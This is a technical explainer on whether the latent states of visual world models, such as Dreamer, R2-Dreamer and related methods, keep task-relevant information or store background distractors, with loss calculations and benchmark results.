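# Latent states in visual world models: do they separate task-relevant information from distractors?

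## World models, latent states and what counts as a distractor

A world model is a learned model that an artificial agent uses to predict how its surroundings will change when it acts. When the agent sees through a camera, the model first compresses the images into a short vector, the latent state, and then predicts changes in that vector instead of in the pixels. Compression discards some of what the images show, but it doesn't by itself determine what is kept. An image of a robot at work, for example, also shows shadows, passers-by and whatever is on the screen behind the robot. Researchers studying distractors in world models ask whether the latent state keeps the parts of the image that matter for the task.

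In the usual test case, a flat, two-legged figure called the walker has to walk across a simulated floor while a video of, say, street traffic plays behind it. The walker comes from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of simulated control tasks built on a physics engine. Its state consists of eighteen numbers that describe the positions and velocities of its body parts. At every step the agent chooses an action, here six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward between 0 and 1, which combines an upright torso, sufficient height and forward speed. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Episodes in the suite last 1,000 steps, so no return can exceed 1,000. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and learning the task means finding a policy with a high expected return.

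A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action alone determine the probabilities of each possible next state.

An agent that works from a camera receives an image instead of the eighteen numbers. The image is often 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, or 12,288 values. When a traffic video plays behind the walker, most of those values come from the video.

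### The parts of a world model

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, build their model from parts common in the field. An encoder computes the latent state from the current image, along with earlier images and actions, because a single frame does not show how fast a leg is swinging. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward model predicts the reward from the same inputs. Some systems, including the Dreamer family, add a decoder that reconstructs the image from the latent state during training.

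Once the model is good enough, the agent can practise inside it, starting from the latent state of a real observation. The policy selects an action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and the reward model predicts the reward. Repeating this cycle for a fixed number of steps, fifteen in *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022), produces an imagined rollout. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward in these rollouts, and the agent then returns to the real environment to collect new experience for the model.

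Other systems choose actions by planning instead of using a policy. In model-predictive control, the agent runs many candidate action sequences through the dynamics model, picks the one with the best predicted outcome, carries out the first part and plans again. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner of this kind that works without reward. The agent receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions that lead to the goal.

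Either way, the policy or planner bases its decisions only on the latent state. If that state includes traffic, the dynamics model has to predict the traffic, and a policy has to learn from experience that the traffic makes no difference.

### Four kinds of information

Wang and colleagues sort the contents of a scene with a domestic example. A person opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The movement startles a bird outside. The weather happens to be fine, and far away a jet plane crosses the sky. The person's actions affect the curtain and the bird, which makes these two controllable; the weather and the plane are uncontrollable. The curtain and the weather influence how much sunlight comes in, so they are reward-relevant, and the bird and the plane are not. The same grid accommodates the simulated scenes in the authors' experiments:

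| | Reward-relevant | Reward-irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | The curtain; the walker's body | The bird; loose blocks on a robot's desk |
| **Uncontrollable** | The weather; noise in a sensor that feeds into the reward | The plane; background video; camera jitter |

Only the curtain matters to the decision, because opening it is best however bright the day is. If a distractor is anything visible that the agent could ignore without losing reward, then the weather is a distractor too, even though it affects the reward.

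Wang and colleagues make this precise by writing the reward as a sum, r = r_x + r_y. Here x is the part of the world that the agent acts on, and y is a part that evolves independently of x and the actions and does not affect x. The expected return is then the expected total of r_x plus the expected total of r_y. The second total is the same for every policy, so whichever policy does best on r_x does best overall, and the agent can drop y. The bird falls under a different condition, which allows a reward-irrelevant part to respond to anything, including actions, provided that it influences only itself.

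Requiring the reward to be a sum of separate terms is a real restriction. Even the paper's own example meets it only loosely, because sunlight through a window is closer to a product of curtain and weather: opening the curtain lets in more light on a bright day. Something the agent cannot control may also still matter to its task. A sailor cannot control the wind but has to account for it, because it moves the boat. In Reacher, another Control Suite task, a two-link arm has to touch a target whose position changes at random between episodes. The arm cannot move the target, but the agent has to know where the target is to reach it. The reward depends on the relative positions of arm and target and does not split into a term for each, so the target has to stay in x with the arm.

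An object's appearance does not determine whether it is a distractor. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave the definition of relevance open, so that it depends on the objective the designer chooses. If an agent's task were to count cars, the traffic would be the signal and the walker would be the distractor. They also point out that a model that only watches cannot tell whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters for the task; reward supplies that information.

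### The exogenous block MDP

Much of the theory deals with the plane's corner of the grid, where distractors are both uncontrollable and reward-irrelevant. The standard formal model comes from Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. They imagine an agent walking along a path beside a pond. Its camera shows the path, but also ducks, ripples, people in the background and shifting light. The true state of this world, z, has two components: the endogenous state s, which is the agent's position, and the exogenous state ξ, which is everything else. The model assumes that

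p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

where a is the action and the primes mark the next time step. The agent's next position depends on its present position and its action. The next arrangement of the ducks depends only on the present arrangement. The starting values of s and ξ are independent as well, and in the version that Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, use, the reward is a function of s and a alone.

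"Block" refers to a further assumption, that two different states can never produce the same image, so an ideal encoder φ* can recover s from any single observation. For the walker, s is the eighteen numbers and ξ is the index of the current video frame. Luo and colleagues give the dynamics of a looping video with N frames as ξ_t = (ξ_{t−1} + 1) mod N. The renderer combines s and ξ into the image.

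Separating the endogenous state from the exogenous one would reduce the number of states a learner has to handle. A learner that treats every combination of the two as a separate state faces |S| × |Ξ| states. With a thousand positions and a thousand video frames, that is a million states instead of a thousand. Efroni and colleagues proved that the amount of data their algorithm needs grows with |S| and does not depend directly on |Ξ|, as long as the endogenous state changes almost deterministically.

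These assumptions exclude many cases, though. A duck that wanders onto the path and blocks the agent makes s′ depend on ξ, as does any distractor that touches the task object, such as a stray block that rolls against the cube a robot is trying to lift. A duck that flees from the agent makes ξ′ depend on s, as with the bird behind the curtain. The assumptions also exclude weather that changes the reward. Wang and colleagues raise the problem of a common cause and leave it to future work. Suppose a wind pushes the walker and also sways the trees behind it. The wind must belong to s because it alters the walker's next state, and the trees must also belong to s because they depend on the wind, so the formal split still exists but places the trees in the task state.

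The block assumption fails whenever the image hides part of the state, such as when a passer-by hides the walker's leg. Strictly speaking, it also fails for any single frame, because one frame doesn't show velocities. Some methods get around this by stacking three consecutive frames into one observation.

Camera shake fits the model even though it changes every pixel, including those that show the walker. The equation restricts how s and ξ evolve, but not how the image mixes them. In theory, then, camera shake and a background video are the same kind of distractor. They are very different for a method that divides the image into regions, because camera shake isn't confined to one region.

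### Removal, partition and robust return

The claim that a method "separates" relevant from irrelevant information can mean three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Removal means that nobody could recover the distractor from the latent state. Luo and colleagues define a strict version, perfect denoising: two images that share the same s must get exactly the same latent state, and two images with different s must get different ones. Since no trained encoder is likely to manage that, they measure how close it comes. Let P be the average distance between the latent states of two images that share s but differ in their distractor, and N the average distance for two images drawn at random. The denoising factor is

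DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

The measure equals 1 for the ideal encoder and 0 when changing the background alone moves the latent state as far as changing everything. A high value is good evidence that the encoder has removed the background, but not proof, since even a small displacement may be enough to identify the background. A probe, a small separate network trained to predict the distractor from the latent state, tests more directly whether the distractor can be recovered.

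Partition is a weaker claim about the model as a whole, because the model still stores the distractor, but in a component that the policy does not use. In StarWM, for instance, a "residual stream" helps to reconstruct the background during training but is not used in imagined rollouts. A probe on the entire model would find the background traffic, but this would not mean that the method had failed. It would count against the method if the component that the policy uses encoded the traffic, or if the other component encoded one of the walker's legs.

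Robust return means that the agent still earns high reward when distractors are present, whatever its latent state contains. Freed and colleagues report a clear case of robust return without removal. They had a simulated robot arm lift a cube in front of real indoor scenes, with a new scene for each episode. DreamerV3-12M, a reconstruction-based model with about 10.5 million parameters, reached a return of 607, and their own model, VIBES, reached 562, a difference that was not statistically significant. They then took frames from each model's experience and looked up the five most similar latent states from other episodes. For DreamerV3-12M, 40.9% of these neighbours showed the same room as the original frame. For VIBES the figure was 8.0%, and an encoder that ignored the room would score about 1.1%, because there were 88 rooms. So DreamerV3-12M earned a high return even though its latent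 state was organised largely around the scenery. VIBES came much closer to removing the scenery from its latent state, though it did not remove it completely, and this difference between the models could not be seen from their returns.

An encoder can also discard too much. If it outputs the same vector for every image, it removes all the distractors but also all information about the walker. This failure is called collapse, and it is why perfect denoising also requires different task states to stay distinct.

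### How researchers test for distractors

The Control Suite is still a standard benchmark in 2026, though *V-Simba* (2026) leaves out the tasks that have become too easy. The original suite cannot test how a model handles distractors, because the background never changes and every change in the image reflects a change in the task state. The simplest modification puts a natural video behind the agent. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the bluest pixels, mostly sky, with greyscale clips.

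Small differences in the distractor video matter a lot. Luo and colleagues found that greyscale video, the most common choice in the studies they reviewed, was not much harder than a clean background for some methods. Zhang and colleagues show the same kind of video either in order or as randomly chosen frames. A model that stores whatever helps prediction would tend to keep ordered video, because it is predictable, but not random frames.

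Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, combined three kinds of change on six of the tasks: videos in the background, shifts in the colour of every object, and movements of the camera. Each change can range from barely noticeable to severe, and can stay fixed within an episode or vary from frame to frame. One of the stronger methods they tested, which had no world model, kept 80% of its distractor-free score with camera movement alone, 97% with colour changes and 87% with video. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 68% with all three together, but it kept only 42%. The best average over the six tasks in this combined setting, the easier of the two with moving distractors, was 343 out of 1,000. Freed and colleagues (2026), who list that result beside their own, reached 701 on background videos that the agent had not seen in training.

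A distractor that the agent has seen during training poses a different problem from one that it first meets in the test. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) introduced a benchmark for the second problem, in which agents train in one clean environment and then face new colours and video backgrounds. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) distinguishes two levels of difficulty, "video easy", with little movement in the background, and "video hard", where nearly all the older methods did badly. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) likewise used the Distracting Control Suite to test agents trained in a clean environment, so a score on that suite is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent saw during training. In an intermediate arrangement, videos play during both training and testing, but the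 test videos are different.

Stone and colleagues ran several of these versions. After clean training, the best methods they tested lost half their score when a video replaced less than a tenth of the background's brightness. Training with videos helped up to a point. As the number of training videos grew, scores on those videos fell, and scores on unseen videos rose before levelling off.

An experiment can show whether a training objective makes a world model store distractors only if the distractors are present during training. A model trained only on clean images has had none to store. If it fails when a video of traffic plays in the background, its encoder could not handle unfamiliar input. That is a real weakness, but it is little evidence of whether the objective would have made the model store the traffic if it had been in the training images.

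## Dreamer: why reconstruction stores the background

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from images and then practise inside it. Danijar Hafner and co-authors have published four generations, and many world models designed to resist distractors are modified versions of one of them. The first three generations share a design called the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced for an earlier agent, PlaNet. The third generation, DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*), is a common baseline in recent comparisons. Its training loss explains why the latent state stores background details, such as traffic, that are irrelevant to the reward.

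### The recurrent state-space model

Dreamer's latent state has two parts. The recurrent state, h_t, is a vector that serves as the model's memory. The sample, z_t, adds what the current image shows. (It is unrelated to the z that stands for the true state of the world in the exogenous block MDP.) At each time step the model performs three operations:

1. A recurrent network computes the new memory from the old memory, the old sample and the last action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). The new image plays no part yet.
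2. From h_t alone, a dynamics predictor computes how probable each possible value of z_t is. This distribution, p(z_t | h_t), is the prior.
3. The encoder combines h_t with the new image, o_t, and computes a revised distribution, q(z_t | h_t, o_t). This is the posterior, and the model draws z_t from it.

Suppose the walker's left leg was swinging forward a moment ago. The memory h_t records this, the prior gives high probability to the positions the leg could have reached by now, and the posterior narrows these down once the image arrives. PlaNet represents z_t as a vector of continuous numbers with Gaussian noise, while DreamerV3 uses a list of discrete codes, each drawn from a fixed set of options.

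Imagined rollouts contain no images, so there the model draws z_t from the prior. The policy receives h_t and z_t together.

The PlaNet experiments showed that the agent needed both the deterministic and the random part of the state. A purely deterministic state cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A purely random state has trouble retaining information over many steps. Hafner and colleagues also made sure that an image can influence the latent state only through the sampled z_t. Any image information the decoder uses must therefore have passed through z_t at some step, and one term of the loss penalizes passing information this way.

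### The four terms of the loss

Training adjusts all the networks together on recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. At each step the loss has four kinds of term:

image loss = −ln p(o_t | h_t, z_t)

reward loss = −ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t)

continuation loss = −ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

KL loss = KL[ q(z_t | h_t, o_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ]

The image loss is the reconstruction loss. PlaNet's decoder outputs a mean for each colour value of each pixel, and the model treats the true value as Gaussian around that mean with a variance of one, so the loss is half the squared error summed over all the values, plus a constant. PlaNet treats the reward, a single number, in the same way. DreamerV3 predicts the reward by classification, assigning probabilities to a range of possible values. The continuation flag c_t is 1 while the episode goes on and 0 when it ends. It matters in games where the player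 can die, but hardly at all in the Control Suite, where episodes run for a fixed time.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, which is how much information the image added to what the memory already predicted. It is measured here in nats. One bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, is 0.69 nats. DreamerV3 applies the KL term twice. One copy, with weight 1, trains only the prior, to match the posterior. The other, with weight 0.1, trains only the encoder, to produce codes that are easier to predict. Both switch off when the divergence is below one nat, because constant pressure to be predictable could cause collapse, where the latent state contains nothing about the image.

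Only the KL loss discourages the model from storing information, and it penalizes a bit about a passing car as much as a bit about the walker's knee. The image loss determines how much storing each bit reduces the total loss.

### What one bit is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how uneven the gains are. Take a 64 by 64 colour image, with 12,288 values scaled from 0 to 1, and PlaNet's unit-variance Gaussian loss. Suppose that some part of the scene can look one of two ways with equal probability, and that n values differ by an amount δ between the two versions. A decoder that doesn't know which version is present does best by drawing the average of the two, which is off by δ/2 everywhere. One bit in the latent state removes that error, and the image loss falls by

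n × ½ × (δ/2)² = nδ²/8 nats

The invented cases below apply this formula. The last row applies it to PlaNet's reward loss, where the reward is the only value predicted.

| What the bit records | Values affected (n) | Difference (δ) | Saving per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two brightness patterns the background shows | 10,500 | 0.1 | 13.1 nats |
| Which of two positions a limb is in | 120 | 0.4 | 2.4 nats |
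| Whether a ten-pixel ball is present | 30 | 0.4 | 0.6 nats |
| Whether the reward is 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 nats |

Storing the bit adds at most 0.69 nats of KL. Storing the background bit reduces the reconstruction loss by far more than that, even though the change it describes is so faint that a person might not notice it. The limb differs four times as strongly between its two versions, but it affects so few values that storing its bit reduces the loss by less than a fifth as much. With a KL weight of one, storing the ball doesn't lower the total loss unless it also helps to predict something else. Zhang and colleagues state the general rule that the reconstruction gradient scales with the number of pixels something covers, not with its importance to the dynamics.

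Raising the weight on the KL loss to remove background information would remove the limb first in this example. At a weight of about 3.5, storing the limb bit stops lowering the total loss, whereas storing the background bit keeps lowering it up to a weight of about 19. A higher weight does remove fine texture, where each bit changes only a few pixels, and earlier versions of Dreamer used a stronger penalty for visually complex scenes. But it can't remove something large and irrelevant without also discarding smaller relevant things.

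DreamerV3 takes the opposite approach and penalizes information in the latent state only weakly. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that complex scenes call for a strong penalty because they contain details unnecessary for control, while games with simple graphics call for a weak one because a single pixel may matter. They report that the one-nat allowance and the small weight of 0.1 resolve this dilemma, because the same settings work in every domain they tried. Each stored bit then adds at most about 0.07 nats to the encoder's loss, so storing even the ten-pixel ball lowers the total loss, as does storing nearly everything in the background. Their evidence for the compromise is the agents' returns, which do not measure what the latent state contains.

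### Why the model remembers the background

The calculation so far concerns a single frame. Freed and colleagues point to a second cause, which involves earlier frames. Dreamer models the current image as independent of all earlier images and actions, given the current latent state. The decoder therefore can't copy the background from the previous frame. Any past detail that helps to reconstruct the current image has to be stored in the latent state, whether or not it matters for control. Freed and colleagues call this a "remember everything" incentive.

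The KL loss strengthens the incentive to store the background, because it penalizes only information that the prior did not predict. If the background is a room that stays the same all episode, the background bit adds to the KL loss only once, because the memory then carries it forward. Over fifty frames, storing the bit reduces the image loss by about 656 nats and adds at most 0.69 nats to the KL loss.

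A video that plays in order works in much the same way. Once the latent state records which clip is playing and the current position in it, the prior can predict the next frame, and the image adds little new information. If the prior gives one of the two background patterns a probability of 90%, and is right 90% of the time, encoding the bit takes 0.33 nats on average instead of 0.69. With a perfect prediction, it takes none. The saving is still 13.1 nats per frame. But to get this saving, the dynamics model has to learn how traffic moves, using the same network that has to learn how the walker moves.

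When the frames come in random order, remembering old frames doesn't help predict the next one, so storing each frame incurs the full penalty. Storing the current frame still lowers the total loss, because the penalty of 0.69 is much smaller than the 13.1 reduction in reconstruction loss. Unpredictability therefore stops the model from carrying a distractor forward but doesn't keep it out of the latent state. When Zhang and colleagues probed DreamerV3, they could read off the position of a shape that jumped to a random place at every step.

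*Segment to Focus* (2026) compares more directly what happens with and without the incentive, though in a different kind of model. Latent action models learn from videos without recorded actions. They infer a code for whatever happened between two frames and use it to predict the second frame. When trained to reconstruct the whole frame on a version of the Distracting Control Suite, such a model reproduced the background video, the camera shake and the agent's random colours almost pixel for pixel. Restricting the loss to the pixels inside a mask around the agent was enough to turn the rest of the frame into a vague texture, while the agent stayed sharp.

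### When the model runs out of capacity

In the example above, the background bit and the limb bit are both worth storing, and a model with enough capacity would store both. Irrelevant information does harm when capacity is limited, because the model then prioritizes whatever reduces image loss the most.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) demonstrates this order of priority in a setting without time steps or actions. The researchers used pictures of plain shapes that varied in position and several other factors. They gave a model the true value of each factor, let it pass on only a limited number of nats about them, and gradually raised the limit. Below five nats, the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position, so its pictures showed a blur in the right place. Position is the best use of a small capacity because getting it wrong makes most of the shape's pixels wrong.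 By the same reasoning, a large moving background would be among the first things encoded.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested how a world model's capacity affects control in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*. They trained the original Dreamer on Cheetah Run, a Control Suite task in which a flat two-legged figure has to run as fast as it can, with either a plain or a visually complex background. For each background they trained three agents: one with the standard number of world-model parameters, one with half as many and one with twice as many.

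With the plain background, model size made little difference, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the task. With the complex background, the task was the same, but all three models did much worse, and the return rose with each increase in size. Fu and colleagues conclude that the background was taking up the additional capacity, leaving only the remainder for representing the cheetah.

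Return alone can't establish this, because a busy background also makes the cheetah harder to pick out, and a larger encoder might help with that even if it stored none of the video. The reconstructions do support it, though. On Cheetah Run and on Hopper Stand, where a one-legged figure has to stay upright, Dreamer redrew the background video but failed to capture the outline of the agent. Difficulty in finding the cheetah would not by itself explain why the latent state contained such a good record of the traffic. The experiment covers one task, three sizes and a version of Dreamer that is now three generations behind the latest, but Freed and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on realistic robot scenes, where a DreamerV3 model with 10.5 million parameters did far better than one with 0.7 million.

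Reconstruction can miss small objects even without added distractors. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that in the standard benchmarks, the background is static and the relevant object dominates the image, so storing the whole scene is a reasonable strategy. It becomes less efficient as the scene gets more cluttered or the relevant object gets smaller.

### Why predicting reward doesn't solve the problem

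Dreamer already predicts reward from the same latent state, but this did not keep the latent state focused on the task in the Cheetah Run experiment, where every agent had a reward predictor.

Reconstruction stores the background partly because the image loss is much larger than the reward loss. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the image loss sums errors over height, width and colour channels, while the reward loss concerns one number. With all the weights set to one in DreamerV2, the paper reports a reward loss about two orders of magnitude smaller than the image loss. Similarly, the bottom row of the table above shows that with PlaNet's loss, knowing whether the reward is 0 or 1 reduces the loss by an eighth of a nat. DreamerV3's classification loss raises the maximum reduction from such a bit to 0.69 nats, which is still about a nineteenth of the reduction from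 the background bit.

Ma and colleagues then varied the reward weight on three tasks in which a simulated robot arm pulls a lever up, pulls a handle up sideways or hammers in a screw. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 or 100 could greatly reduce the amount of experience the agent needed. To find out why, they trained models with different weights on one fixed set of recordings of the lever task, so that differences in exploration could not affect the results. The model with a weight of 1 learned a false association between the arm's movement and the lever's. In one recorded sequence the arm failed to lift the lever, but the model predicted that the lever would move and also predicted the wrong reward. A policy trained in such a model learns to wave the arm near the lever. The model with a weight of 100 made the correct prediction, and its latent state also gave a better estimate of the objects'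 true positions.

These scenes have plain backgrounds, so an overweight image loss can do harm without any distractors in the scene. Ma and colleagues' remedy adjusts the weights automatically during training. It minimises

Σ [ L_i / σ_i + ln(1 + σ_i) ]

where L_i stands for the image, reward and KL losses in turn and each σ_i is a number that the model learns. If the logarithm contained σ_i alone, the best σ_i would equal the average size of the loss, and all three scaled losses would settle at 1. The added 1 prevents a very small loss from receiving an enormous weight. The method raised Dreamer's success rates or returns on visual robot tasks by between 10 and 69 percentage points, and the authors also report gains on Control Suite tasks with distractors.

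Reweighting makes the model more likely to store what predicts reward, but it doesn't make the model leave out the rest. In the worked example, a weight of 100 raises the value of the reward bit from 0.125 to 12.5 nats, close to that of the background bit. Storing the background bit still reduces the loss by 13.1 nats and adds at most 0.69. Lowering the image weight would make the background less valuable to store, but it would reduce the value of the limb in the same proportion, because the weight applies to the whole image.

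Dropping the image loss and relying on reward alone also works poorly. When Ma and colleagues did this to DreamerV2, it learned more slowly and its results varied widely between runs. Fu and colleagues illustrate one reason with a humanoid that earns reward for moving forward. The position of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but the policy may need to know the pose of the whole body to choose the next action. They conclude that reward prediction captures too little information, while reconstruction captures too much. Predicting the total of future rewards would in principle require more of the relevant information, but a model usually learns such totals from its own earlier estimates, which makes the training signal unstable.

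DreamerV3 depends even more clearly on reconstruction. On fourteen varied tasks, Hafner and colleagues prevented either the image loss or the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on the image loss. The same loss that makes the latent state store the background also provides most of its information about the agent.

### The argument from scale

Since the harm comes from limited capacity, one response is to use a larger model. A large enough model can store both the traffic and the walker, and the policy can learn to ignore the traffic.

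DreamerV3 offers some support for the idea that larger models benefit from having room for irrelevant detail. The paper tested six model sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on the survival game Crafter and a 3D maze task. Larger models scored higher and needed less experience. With one set of hyperparameters, the algorithm also did well on more than 150 tasks, including ProcGen, a set of sixteen games with randomly generated levels and visual distractions, where it beat methods tuned for the benchmark. But the scaling tests didn't vary the amount of distraction, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from that extra room.

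Dreamer 4 takes the idea much further. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the RSSM with two large transformers and trained them in stages:

1. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters learns to compress video frames and reconstruct them. During training it has to fill in randomly hidden patches of the image, up to 90% of them.
2. A dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. The tokenizer no longer changes, and neither model has received any reward.
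3. The researchers add an input that specifies one of twenty tasks, along with outputs that predict actions and rewards for that task. The dynamics model continues to train on video prediction.
4. The policy improves by practising in imagined rollouts, while the dynamics model stays fixed.

The agent trained on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft and never played the game itself until its evaluation. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had obtained diamonds. The compressed video was also useful for choosing actions. A policy that imitated human players did better when it started from the world model than from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model trained with far more data and computation.

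Dreamer 4 reduces one of the two causes of background storage but largely keeps the other. Its dynamics model has direct access to the last 192 frames, so it relies less on compressing the past into a single recurrent state. The tokenizer still learns from squared error over the whole image and a measure of perceptual similarity, and nothing in its training distinguishes relevant from irrelevant pixels. Dreamer 4 is designed to achieve high return from a latent state that contains as much of the scene as possible. It has no mechanism intended to remove distractors or separate them from task-relevant information.

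Storing the background is useful when the task changes. Hafner and colleagues had already argued for PlaNet that a task-independent dynamics model could transfer to other tasks, and Dreamer 4 uses one pretrained model for twenty. The model can learn most of what it knows without recorded actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of training video included actions, its predictions of their effects achieved 85% of the possible improvement on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. A model that keeps only what influences one reward loses the ability to transfer in this way. Freed and colleagues list as a limitation of their own system that the latent state has to be learned again whenever the reward changes, because information that is useless for one task may be essential for the next. If the walker's task changed to counting cars, a world model that had stored the traffic would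 need a new reward predictor and a new policy, whereas one that had removed the traffic would also have to learn a new latent state from the images.

Dreamer 4 takes a lot of compute and data to train. It has two billion parameters, and training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips and thousands of hours of relevant video. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, notes that the model is slower to sample from than its predecessors, which matters for an agent that learns from imagined experience. The model still runs in real time on one GPU.

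Minecraft is also a lenient test of whether storing everything is wise, because trees, stone and water can all become useful to a player and no unrelated traffic video plays in the sky. The diamond results don't show how Dreamer 4 would cope with a background that took up most of the image and never mattered. Even in Minecraft, the model predicts small things less well. Hafner and colleagues report that it draws the inventory screen correctly, but that the items in it are sometimes unclear or change over time. They don't give a cause, and the model's memory of only 9.6 seconds may contribute. But a loss summed over pixels gives little weight to an inventory item, which covers few pixels even when it determines whether the player can make a pickaxe.

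## R2-Dreamer and TD-MPC2: training the latent state without a decoder

Deleting the decoder removes the image loss, which may make Dreamer store the background, but training on the other losses alone worked poorly for DreamerV2. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for DreamerV3. On twenty Control Suite tasks, DreamerV3 without its decoder did far worse than the paper's own decoder-free model, even with clean backgrounds. Without a decoder, the model needs another training signal to make it keep information about what the camera shows.

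### Self-prediction and collapse

In self-prediction, the model learns to predict its own next latent state instead of the next image. In the simplest form, an encoder h turns each image into a latent state, z_t = h(o_t), and a dynamics model d predicts the next one. The loss is

‖d(z_t, a_t) − h(o_{t+1})‖²

This formula contains no pixels, so a large background doesn't automatically carry more weight than a small limb. But the encoder produces both the input and the target, so it can reduce the loss to zero by collapsing to a constant output.

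The usual way to prevent collapse is a stop-gradient. During training, the model treats the target h(o_{t+1}) as a fixed vector and adjusts the prediction to match it. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, but the stop-gradient changes the training updates so that the encoder doesn't drift toward that solution. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identified this one-sided update and a predictor that learns faster than the encoder as crucial for avoiding collapse. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proved that stop-gradients prevent collapse in linear models. Researchers were using stop-gradients before this theory existed. According to *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they first thought that the target had to come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, until experiments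 on image recognition suggested that the stop-gradient was what prevented collapse.

Avoiding collapse guarantees that the latent state contains some information, but not that this information is relevant to the task. The 2022 analysis showed that, in an idealised setting, self-prediction extracts the main components of the matrix of transition probabilities between states. When a video plays behind the walker, that matrix describes changes in both the video and the walker's position, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

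### R2-Dreamer's redundancy loss

R2-Dreamer keeps DreamerV3's recurrent model, its other losses and its method of learning a policy. It replaces the decoder with a single linear layer, the projector, and the image loss with a comparison between two of the model's own vectors:

1. The encoder turns the image into an embedding, e_t.
2. The recurrent model combines e_t with its memory to form the latent state, (h_t, z_t).
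3. The projector maps the latent state to a vector k_t of the same length as e_t.
4. Over a batch of 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 images, the training code rescales every component of k_t and e_t to have mean zero and variance one. It then computes the correlation C_ij between component i of k_t and component j of e_t.

The loss is

Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

with α = 0.0005. The diagonal terms reward each component of k_t for rising and falling with its counterpart in the embedding. The off-diagonal terms penalize it for tracking any of the others, which discourages the model from recording the same fact many times over.

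Suppose the vectors have 1,000 components. If the model collapses, all the correlations are zero and the diagonal terms add up to 1,000. If every component records only the walker's height, the diagonal terms are zero, but the 999,000 off-diagonal correlations all equal 1, and their weighted sum is about 500. The loss reaches zero only when each component of k_t is perfectly correlated with its counterpart in e_t and uncorrelated with the other components. As in self-prediction, the target e_t is fixed when the model computes this loss, but the encoder still learns from the loss because e_t is also an input to the latent state.

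The rescaling matters for small objects. A component that records the position of a ten-pixel ball counts as much as one that records the brightness of the sky, whereas a pixel loss would give the sky more weight. To test this, Morihira and colleagues made a benchmark called DMC-Subtle by shrinking the important objects in five Control Suite tasks. For example, they shrank the ball in the ball-in-cup task to a twelfth of its usual size and the Reacher target to a third. R2-Dreamer did substantially better on DMC-Subtle than DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and the other baselines. On the twenty ordinary Control Suite tasks and on fifty robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, it performed about as well as the strongest baseline.

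R2-Dreamer also trained faster than DreamerV3. It took 4.4 hours to complete a million steps of Walker Walk on one consumer graphics card. A DreamerV3 built on the same code took 7.0 hours, 1.59 times as long, and the official DreamerV3 code took 6.6 hours, about 1.5 times as long.

None of these benchmarks has a moving background, which is a serious gap. This loss can easily leave out a static background, because something that never changes can't correlate with anything. But if the background is a video and the encoder has a component that tracks a passing car, the diagonal term rewards the latent state for tracking the car too. The paper's derivation presents this term as a substitute for maximizing the information that the latent state shares with the image, and the term doesn't exclude irrelevant information. Morihira and colleagues suggest that their results on tiny objects may carry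 over to moving distractors, but they leave the test to future work. Zhang and colleagues ran that test in their StarWM study, with both ordered and random video.

### Agreement between altered copies

Other decoder-free methods train the model to treat two slightly altered copies of each image alike. *DreamerPro* (2021) trains the model to match both copies in the same way to a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes. It outperformed Dreamer on Control Suite tasks with plain backgrounds and with natural ones. The alterations are random shifts of a few pixels, and when Morihira and colleagues removed them, DreamerPro did almost as badly as Dreamer without a decoder. But adding the shifts to R2-Dreamer made it significantly worse on DMC-Subtle, where the target may be only a few pixels in size.

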